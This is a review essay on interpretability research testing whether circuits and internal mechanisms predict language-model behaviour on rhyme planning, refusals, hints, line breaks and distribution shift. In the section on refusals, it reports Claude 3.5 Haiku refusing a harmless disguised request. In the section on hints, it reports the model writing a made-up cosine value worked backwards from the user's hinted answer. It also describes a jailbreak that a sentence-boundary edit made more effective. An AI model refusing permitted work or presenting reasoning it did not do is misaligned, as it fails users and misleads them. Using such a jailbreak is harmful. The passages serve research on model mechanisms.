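Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and this might be why it later writes "Austin". But it would probably have written "is" without that representation, so this would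 be forward planning without backward planning. Ameisen also worked on the original Haiku study, so this follow-up isn't fully independent of it.

Maar and colleagues use a similar pair of definitions, but their test of a rhyme plan accepts any word in a rhyme family, such as words ending in "-ight". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ask the narrower question of which token holds the rhyme information that a model later uses. They do not test whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme.

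In the table, "B" stands for a billion weights.

| Study | Open models | What had to happen in a couplet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing one word's feature changes the next word, the middle and the ending | No planning found on the "grab it" couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Changing the rhyme features changes the ending, and the new line suits the new rhyme better than the old line did | The ending often changes in larger models, but the line shows little preparation |
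| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line leads to its rhyme more often than chance | Found in all models, though weaker in small ones |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Replacing the activity at the line break changes the rhyme | Found only in Gemma-3-27B |

### The rhyme word and the line break

Maar and colleagues used 1,050 opening lines from ten rhyme families. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the model's activity at the end of many lines rhyming with "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added the result to the model's activity at a single token of a new "sick" line. All but two of the models, both among the weakest at rhyming, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced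 the original one.

In every model, though, this change worked at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, where altering a word's activity is close to swapping the word for another. A model that picks its rhyme only at the end of the second line would also pass this test, because the earlier activity it uses to produce a rhyme would now represent "pain" instead of "sick". The success across all 23 models therefore shows that they use the first line's rhyme word, but not when they pick the answering rhyme.

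A change at the line break is a better test of the Haiku finding, because that is where the planned words were. Maar and colleagues saw a pronounced effect from such a change only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, they traced much of the effect to two attention heads (units that move information between tokens). Altering only those heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in the four couplets they analysed.

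Ma and Rui reached a similar result with another method. They ran a model on one opening line, saved its internal activity at a token, and pasted that activity into a run on a different line. For example, they could paste activity from a line ending in "fear" into a run on a matching line ending in "fright". When they pasted at the line break in every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of samples, while none of the other 13 models did so in more than 7%. Pasting at the last word switched the rhyme in far more models, including the largest Qwen model (76% of samples) and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (75%).

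In Gemma-3-27B, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui attribute most of this transfer to five attention heads. Their test used only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples each, so the rates are uncertain. At the best single layer, the estimate for the line break was 63% (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much wider than that uncertainty.

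Gemma models also split a comma and the line break after it into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama models keep them as one. This makes the families harder to compare, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text the same way as the 27B model, and pasting at the line break changed their rhymes in at most 1% of samples.

Ma and Rui also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme word better from activity at the line break than from activity at the first word of the next line. Yet two of those three models barely used the information at the line break, so a probe can find a "plan" that has little effect on what the model writes.

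Anthropic's more recent *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents English descriptions of internal activity in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to these descriptions, the model plans to end a couplet with "rabbit", which fits the earlier finding about Haiku. But the Qwen and Llama results show that being able to read a rhyme at the line break isn't enough to establish planning without an intervention to back it up.

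### Whether the line prepares for its ending

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the "grab it" line that Haiku had completed, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched for planning at each step of the line and found no features that met their conditions. Features for sounds and features for compulsion (active on phrases like "had to grab") seemed to combine at the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find much the same mechanism in Haiku.

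The two models probably came out differently because they write this line in different ways, not because of the strict definition. Haiku would seem to meet that definition too, since suppressing "rabbit" changed the word "like", the words after it and the ending. But the definition could have excluded a vaguer plan in Gemma-2-2B, because it doesn't count a feature for a rhyming sound without a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen found such sound features in Qwen-3 models, which represent "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. One couplet is also very little evidence about a model's general behaviour.

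Hanna and Ameisen tested models on 985 opening lines. The largest, Qwen-3 14B, produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It generally showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching line ending became active and made the model attend to the first line, from which it took the sound to rhyme with. A graph with fixed attention doesn't show why the model attends there, so Hanna and Ameisen used separate interventions to establish the reason.

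They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. Larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the model's original second line and from the one it wrote under the intervention. They then let the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the altered line around the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to end with that rhyme, but the model did about equally well with both lines.

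Maar and colleagues used a different test and reached the opposite conclusion about backward planning. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line, so only its remaining words could indicate the rhyme. In all 23 models, the completions fell in the intended rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

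Differences in the tests can explain this disagreement, but differences between models can't, since both groups tested Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the rhyme, so it might find the rhyme whatever the line said, and a small amount of preparation would be hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed the other hints, which makes slight preparation visible, and required only a better-than-chance result.

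The test may also pick up something other than planning. The average activity for lines ending in "-ight" probably contains some of the meaning of "night" and "light" as well as their sound. A model steered with that average might start writing about light and then end on "light" because it fits the subject. In one example, steering changed the ending of a line about a bird's wing from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The model could have been preparing a rhyme or just changing the topic, and the test can't easily separate the two.

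The two papers' results differ less than their headline claims. Hanna and Ameisen report that their 8B and 14B models tend towards backward planning. They also found some features in larger models that prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", rather than a whole line. When they boosted these features while models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the chosen word. But few outputs also made sense and adapted the nearby words to fit it, although the share grew with model size. Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Maar and colleagues would report a tendency this weak as planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen would not say on that basis that these models plan their couplets.

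### Planning one or two words ahead

The studies' results agree more closely on planning over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun that will follow. The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

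Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun in cases the models got right, and "an" became less likely. In cases the models got wrong, they multiplied those features by five, which made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features did not have this effect. The interventions barely affected sentences that needed "a", perhaps because the models default to "a" unless something promotes "an".

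Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature directly raises the probability of "an" as a side effect of how the model stores words. They boosted the feature while freezing all the others, which blocks any effect that passes through a further step. Most of the effect on "an" disappeared. This confirms an intervention prediction, and the test was fairly demanding because the direct explanation predicts that the effect would remain.

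Maar and colleagues found the same behaviour in all 23 of their models without using circuits. Steering a model from a noun like "eye" towards one like "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. Nainani and colleagues found a mixture of planning and improvisation in programming tasks. When Gemma-2-2B wrote code to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it added a comma where it could have closed the bracket, apparently because it was already planning to write the "1" that identifies the second item. Suppressing the feature for "1" made the model close the bracket, and the program failed. The model improvised on other tasks, and sometimes a few tokens later in the same task.

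Maar and colleagues' steering method is also a useful baseline for the original study. It needs only averages of the model's activity, whereas the Haiku experiments needed a transcoder with 30 million features. Predicting that a change at the end of the first line will alter the rhyme therefore doesn't require a circuit map. The map helped researchers form hypotheses about which words the model might use and where to look for them. Later researchers used simpler tools to test the line break, which the Haiku study had pointed to.

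The Haiku result was a poor guide to other models. Only one of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested clearly relied on the line break. The negative results don't contradict Lindsey and colleagues, who had called their cases existence proofs and said they could not guarantee similar mechanisms elsewhere. Studies by Hanna and Ameisen and by Maar and colleagues found that larger models generally plan more, but size doesn't determine whether a model relies on the line break. The line break matters in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights and hardly at all in a Llama model with 70 billion. Ma and Rui leave open what in Gemma's design or training makes the difference.

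## Circuits as predictors of the response to a new prompt

Even if a circuit found in one model is a poor guide to other models, it may still accurately predict how that model responds to other prompts. Testing this requires input predictions, which researchers have made much less often than intervention predictions. Most of the examples come from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the longest-running one concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

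### A refusal that starts with a new sentence

Developers train models such as Haiku to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that got Haiku to comply for one sentence before refusing. In the attribution graph for the start of the refusal, features for harmful requests combined with features that are active when a new sentence begins. The researchers took this as a hint that Haiku could have refused earlier but needed a sentence boundary to do it.

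If so, a prompt that delays the boundary should also delay the refusal. The researchers changed the prompt to do this and report that the jailbreak became "somewhat" more effective. The input prediction came true in the one exchange they published, but they didn't report how many attempts they made, so the size and reliability of the effect are unknown.

The new wording might also have helped for some other reason. Lindsey and colleagues mention that Haiku had about a 5% chance of starting to refuse at one point in the original reply, and that replacing a single word of the prompt made refusal likely at the same point. Almost any edit might change the success rate of a jailbreak this sensitive, and the researchers report no comparison edit that left the sentence boundaries alone. Someone could also have made the prediction without a graph, by reading the original exchange and seeing that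 the refusal came at the start of the second sentence.

The probabilities within the original reply are more informative. Partway through the first sentence, about 30% of continuations still avoided complying, so a boundary isn't strictly necessary for that. Slightly later, Haiku almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause, which fits the idea that grammar keeps the model complying once it has started.

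An intervention showed that the prediction had succeeded through a mechanism outside the graph that suggested it. The researchers set the new-sentence features to zero. When they also froze the model's attention patterns, Haiku still refused, usually without the contrasting word that had introduced the original refusal. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku went on complying. The features therefore seem to affect only the phrasing of the refusal when attention is frozen, but to determine whether Haiku refuses at all when attention is free. The graph holds attention fixed, so it can't show the second effect, which the changed prompt relied on.

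### A harmless request that Haiku refuses

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey disguised the same harmful request in a different way, and Haiku refused it outright. They reported this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results that Anthropic asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting.

The first study had suggested that Haiku complies if it detects only the dangerous topic, and refuses if it also detects what the user wants to do. In the new graph, however, the topic led to the refusal almost by itself, and the verb that made the request harmful contributed little.

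This implies that Haiku would still refuse if the verb were harmless. Chen and Lindsey swapped in a harmless verb, and Haiku refused. This test was harder to pass than the one on sentence boundaries, because most people would expect a model to answer a harmless question. Haiku did answer the same question in full when it came in the first disguise. Further tests, using only prompts and answers, confirmed that the second disguise made Haiku more likely to refuse than a plain request did. Chen and Lindsey had chosen this prompt because they expected it to bring the model closer to complying.

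The input prediction is therefore confirmed for this prompt, though the number of trials is again unpublished. But the explanation from the first study failed, since Haiku refused without seeming to detect the harmful verb. The new graph didn't provide another explanation, because the paths into the harmful-request features led back mostly to error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelling resembled jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training. They have no direct evidence for this, but someone who started from that guess could have made the same prediction without a graph.

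### Answers worked backwards from a hint

In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get the user's answer. According to the graph, Haiku had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When a second prompt required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku working from the 64 rather than from the user's suggestion.

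The two graphs imply different responses to a new hint. If the user had suggested 3, Haiku should have written 0.6 for the cosine, while its answer for the square root should have stayed the same. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggestion in both prompts, the cosine calculation consistently ended at the user's suggestion. The square root was always correct, despite some second-guessing. The original hint alone would have been weak evidence, because five times the true cosine is about 3.8, so an honest estimate might also have ended up near 4.

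Both input predictions were confirmed, though the researchers don't say how many suggestions they tried. Whether the graphs helped is less clear. Haiku could do one calculation and not the other, so the simple rule that the model follows a hint when it can't find the answer itself would also have been right both times. To test whether the graphs improve on this rule, researchers would need a problem that Haiku can solve but whose graph shows it working backwards, or one that it can't solve but whose graph shows it ignoring the hint.

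Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that they had a clear guess about the result when they chose these prompts. Their graphs don't show why Haiku attended to the hint, and a researcher would need to know that to predict whether it will use a hint in the next hard problem.

### Familiar names and a wrongly attributed paper

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Features for well-known people and known answers suppress them, which lets Haiku reply.

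The researchers used this "known answer" account to explain why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku declined to name one. On this account, Karpathy's name is familiar enough to turn down the "can't answer" features even though Haiku can't correctly name one of his papers.

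Several of the features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active on the Karpathy prompt, and none were active on the Batson prompt. Suppressing these features strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt made Haiku decline to answer, and activating them on the Batson prompt made it invent a paper.

These results confirm intervention predictions and show that some features carried over from a question about sport to a question about research. They don't confirm an input prediction, because Lindsey and colleagues already knew how the unaltered model answered both questions. The researchers report no test of an input prediction, but they could run one by measuring the known-answer features while Haiku answers a question about where each of 200 scientists works, then forecasting which of these scientists it will credit with a paper they didn't write. The forecast would have to beat a simple baseline,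 such as how often each name appears online.

Some interventions also went against the account. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. In general, the researchers had to push features far above their natural levels to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. This makes forecasts riskier, because the missing parts may determine the answer when features are at their natural levels.

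### Misleading the model's character count

The clearest success comes from the task of predicting line breaks. Old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that continues such a text must predict where each line ends. This is difficult because the model receives the text as tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. The model estimates both the number of characters since the last line break and the usual line width. Some attention heads compare the two to estimate how much room is left. If the next word is too long for that space, the model predicts a line break. In the main example, the limit was 50 characters and the line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum" with its full stop, needed ten more, and Haiku gave a line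 break a probability of 0.79.

Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. The researchers found that in records of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break, these heads attend to the marker `@@` instead. The researchers therefore inserted `@@` into the aluminium passage, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to both the marker and the earlier line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, as expected.

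To test whether any strange characters would disrupt the prediction, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same two positions. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of those looked like code or separators. Sequences that disrupted the counting heads' attention more also tended to have a larger effect on the prediction, so a general response to strange characters is an unlikely explanation.

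A further test makes it less likely that symbols from code made Haiku less inclined to expect wrapped prose, whatever its character count. The researchers asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and the marker misled it here too, whichever order the choices came in. But if the text after the marker was longer than the other piece, Haiku chose the other piece as shorter, as we would expect if it starts counting at the marker. For example, a 30-character line with ten characters after the marker would seem shorter than a 20-character line, but not if 25 characters followed the marker.

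This input prediction is confirmed, and few people would have thought of `@@` without studying the heads. However, the test of 180 sequences used only one passage, and the researchers compared attention with the results afterwards rather than using it to predict which sequences would work. A blind search through the same sequences would also have found the disruptive ones, although it wouldn't have explained them.

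Gurnee and colleagues started the project with a simpler approach, using only probes and interventions, and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents line width separately from the current count. They learned from the features what to look for. They also made a correct prediction about the model's internals. After finding one head that detects the approaching end of a line, they predicted that the model would need others, since a single head couldn't supply enough detail about the remaining space.

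### A published circuit on prompts that should break it

The indirect-object task asks a model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the tempting wrong one is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of attention heads. Researchers usually summarise what it does in three steps:

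1. Find the names in the sentence: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that appears more than once, which removes John.
3. Output the name that is left, Mary.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict which prompts would confuse GPT-2. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening, which names both people, and the part where John gives something away. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This confirms the prediction with a good control, although the researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

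However, the three steps imply an error rate higher than 23%. If both names appear twice, the second step discards both, so a model that followed the steps exactly and then guessed between the names would be wrong about half the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined this gap in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote 200 prompts in which each name appears twice and 200 in which the name in Mary's place appears three times and the name in John's place appears twice. For each kind, they measured how strongly the full model and the circuit running alone preferred the right name, using the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means a preference for the wrong name.

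| Mentions of each name | What the three steps imply | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | No preference | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times, John twice | John, if the most repeated name loses | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The prediction from the three steps failed on both new kinds of prompt. When each name appeared twice, the full model's score of 2.12 corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of Mary, or a probability of 89%. When Mary appeared three times, the odds were still more than 3 to 1 in her favour.

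The circuit running alone erred in the opposite direction. Its results suggested that the extra mentions would do little harm, but the full model's preference fell by almost two thirds between the first row and the last. Nainani and colleagues traced the error to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace the activity on every path outside it with an average over many prompts. In the original prompts only John repeats, so the circuit's heads for detecting repeats receive information only from the second "John", not from the repeated "Mary". The isolated circuit therefore suppresses John every time and gets the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model.

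The researchers then repeated the circuit search on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for the prompts with two mentions of each name and 20 more for the others. The added connections carry information about the repeats of "Mary". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is true of the list of parts, but predicting the model's answer requires a description of what the parts do, and the description used for the forecast was wrong.

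It is still not fully clear how GPT-2 chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues noticed that it does better when the right name comes first, and they traced this to a head that attends mostly to whichever name appears first. They explained the pattern using the same prompts in which they found it, so the explanation is post hoc.

Other published circuits also give different outputs from the full model on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists some of the worst cases. In one, the prompt was Python code followed by notes on its inputs, and the next input to be described was `node`. The full model's top guess was "node", but the isolated circuit's was "file", a word from a different prompt that had supplied the activity outside the circuit. A search for worst cases doesn't measure how common such failures are, but it shows that a circuit can have them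 despite a good average score.

### Whether a new prompt uses the same circuit

In 2026, several groups used much larger sets of prompts to test whether a circuit found on some prompts is also the one a model uses on others.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt that a model answered correctly. The method follows the signals that determine where an attention head attends, which Anthropic's graphs leave out. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, another small model, they formed more groups, based on surface wording such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

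One of the heads that copies the answer appeared in both GPT-2 groups but received different information in each. When the right name came second, the head used a signal that marked that name as the second item in a pair. When the right name came first, that signal couldn't identify it, and the head relied on vaguer cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions of the signals suggestive rather than conclusive because a language model wrote them. Across four languages, they similarly found that the model reused the same components but often with signals specific to one language. A researcher who knew only which heads were involved would have missed these differences.

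Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject, as in "The book on the table" followed by "is" rather than "are". They computed a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with the circuits for the other. Because people can phrase a task in any number of ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find one circuit that covers every phrasing, or reliably predict how steering a circuit will affect an untested template.

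But circuits can overlap little even when the model is doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and its format fixed and changed only how common the words were. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated runs on words of the same frequency. Connections found for one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

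Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models on a task with two rules that used different parts of the network, and the tests did detect it. They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits overstated the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection from a selected part instead of only the connections that the search chose.

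This weakens Wu and colleagues' argument from overlap alone but doesn't refute it, because a new sentence template is a bigger change than a rarer word. A more direct check would be to run the circuit from one group of templates on prompts from the other. Franco and colleagues' evidence is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the search, since they found that the same head used different information.

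The results also depend on the size of the parts that make up a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions, with 1,000 examples of each task. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, about 89% of the parts in a typical prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But under their main method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When they built circuits from single neurons, each circuit mattered mainly for its own task, but the share of recurring parts fell to about 4%.

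The large parts and the neurons each have a drawback for forecasting an answer. The large parts that help with one addition problem will probably help with the next, but they also help with science questions, so we learn little about addition from them. The neurons are more informative about addition, but most of them will be different in the next problem.

The choice of search method adds further uncertainty. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for the larger parts. The circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Switching methods may therefore change the circuit more than switching tasks does.

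Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy. They run a search many times, leaving out a random selection of the examples each time, and keep only the parts that the search selects almost every time. With high statistical confidence, the decision to keep or reject such a part then stays the same after up to r changes to the set of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − t) / log(p), rounded down

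Here t is the share of runs that must agree, and p is the probability of leaving out each example. If t is 0.95 and p is 0.9, r is 5, so adding, removing or replacing up to five examples would not affect the result.

On shifted sets of images, such as photographs from unusual angles, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 small, the method needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same accuracy or better. But a new sentence template could replace every example in the set, far more than five. The accuracy figures are also for circuits running alone, and the indirect-object circuit did very well alone on prompts that were harder for the full model.

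## Predicting behaviour under distribution shift from internal structure

The isolated indirect-object circuit was a poor predictor of the full model's behaviour on harder prompts. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar problem with other ways of simplifying a network.

### Simplified models that stop matching the original

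Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer language models on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. The models made no errors on familiar arrangements of brackets and almost none on new arrangements, but on strings with deeper nesting they were right about 75% of the time.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, as people often do to make it easier to interpret. They kept only the few directions along which its internal activity varied most over 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still closed almost every bracket correctly, but the simplified model did considerably worse. Someone using the simplified model to predict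 the original's behaviour would have expected errors that the original didn't make.

Another simplification made each token attend only to the earlier token that had received the most attention. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and so erred in the opposite direction, overstating the original's accuracy.

The directions kept in the first simplification seem to encode coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These may be enough for familiar strings, while the original model relies on finer distinctions for new ones.

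The gap also appeared in four-layer models that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was widest for an attention head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. On repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, a version with this head simplified made the same prediction 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket to close.

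Each simplified model can be treated as a set of predictions about how the original model will behave on given inputs. These predictions failed under several distribution shifts. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the problem worse.

### Checking whether a known mechanism still works

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) kept the full model in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found a mechanism on ordinary prompts, then predicted whether the model's answer to each altered prompt was right by checking whether the mechanism still worked on that prompt. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights.

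They start with a hypothesis about a variable that the model must compute. In a version of the indirect-object task, the variable is whether the name mentioned only once came first or second. To find where the model stores it, Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions, which copy part of the model's activity from one prompt into another. Here is an example with invented names:

1. In "Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a computer to", the right answer is Anna, the first name.
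2. In the same sentence about Grace and Paul, with Grace as the giver, the right answer is Paul, the second name.
3. The researchers copy the suspected position activity from the Grace prompt into the Anna prompt.
4. If that activity stores the position, the model should now answer Tom, the second name in the Anna prompt. If it stores the name itself, the model should answer Paul.

The variable usually occupies some directions within the activity, so copying everything would bring over unrelated information. If a is the activity in the receiving prompt and b the activity in the other one, the intervention sets

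new activity = a − P(a) + P(b)

Here P keeps only the part along the chosen directions. Training adjusts those directions to make the swaps produce the expected answers as often as possible. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly.

**Counterfactual simulation** applies the same swap to an altered prompt. Suppose the names are now two Chinese poets, Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu, written in Chinese characters. Li Qingzhao is the giver, so the right answer is the second name. The researchers copy the position activity from this prompt into a sample of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model's answer switches to the second name in nine out of ten of them, the position activity correctly indicated the second name and the model's answer about the poets is probably right, but if it switches in only one out of ten, the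 answer about the poets is probably wrong.

**Value probing** takes less compute because it needs no swaps on the new prompt. The researchers train a simple classifier on ordinary prompts to label the position activity "first" or "second". On an altered prompt, they measure the classifier's confidence in the more likely value. If confidence is low, the activity doesn't clearly resemble either value, so they predict an error.

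Both methods give each answer a score, and AUC-ROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC-ROC of 0.5 on average.

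### Where the causal variable helped

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, each with two kinds of altered prompt. Besides the name task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter.

They compared their methods with two baselines. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. The other was an ordinary probe, which they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activity chosen without the causal analysis. The table gives the best AUC-ROC across all versions of each method.

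| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese characters | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Names: reworded question | 98% → 71% | 0.816 | 0.650 | 0.749 |
| Prices: lira sign for dollar sign | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Prices: typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.875 | 0.777 | 0.840 |
| Cities: labels in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.812 |
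| Cities: misleading examples | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam: new option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| Exam: distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.660 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. Its largest lead over both baselines was on the Chinese names, where confidence in the first tokens of the answer scored 0.767. All three methods scored nearly the same on the exam questions with new option labels. Confidence was clearly better on the longer Harry Potter passages, but this was confidence in the tokens that contained the answer, which scored only 0.491 when the researchers reworded the question. A user would have had trouble knowing in advance which confidence measure to trust.

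Confidence also did well on ordinary prompts, scoring 0.810 on the unaltered exam questions, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation. Value probing was erratic, scoring 0.870 on prices with typing errors but 0.611 on the Chinese names.

A further experiment suggests that counterfactual simulation, the internal check, is most useful when the shift is large enough to cause many errors. The researchers gave the model two example cities from one country and then asked about a city somewhere else. When the examples came from Vietnam, accuracy barely fell, and confidence scored 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% and confidence dropped to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

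A good AUC-ROC can still mean many false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches three quarters of the errors and flags a quarter of the right answers. On the price task with lira signs, the model is right 91% of the time, so 1,000 answers would contain 90 errors. The threshold would flag about 68 of those errors and about 228 right answers.

### What the method needs and what it predicts

To use counterfactual simulation, researchers need to know which variable the task depends on and what answer each swap should produce. They also need a set of prompts that the model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues took their hypotheses about the tasks from earlier research. Unlike an ordinary probe, counterfactual simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, which is useful when errors are rare.

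For some tasks, though, anyone with this knowledge could check the answers without looking inside the model. A short program can find the name that appears only once or compare a price with two limits. Huang and colleagues graded the Harry Potter answers mainly by searching for keywords. The exam questions are a more practical case because checking the answers takes expertise. For those questions, the researchers knew only how the model picks an option by its position, and the lead of internal structure over confidence was at most 0.04.

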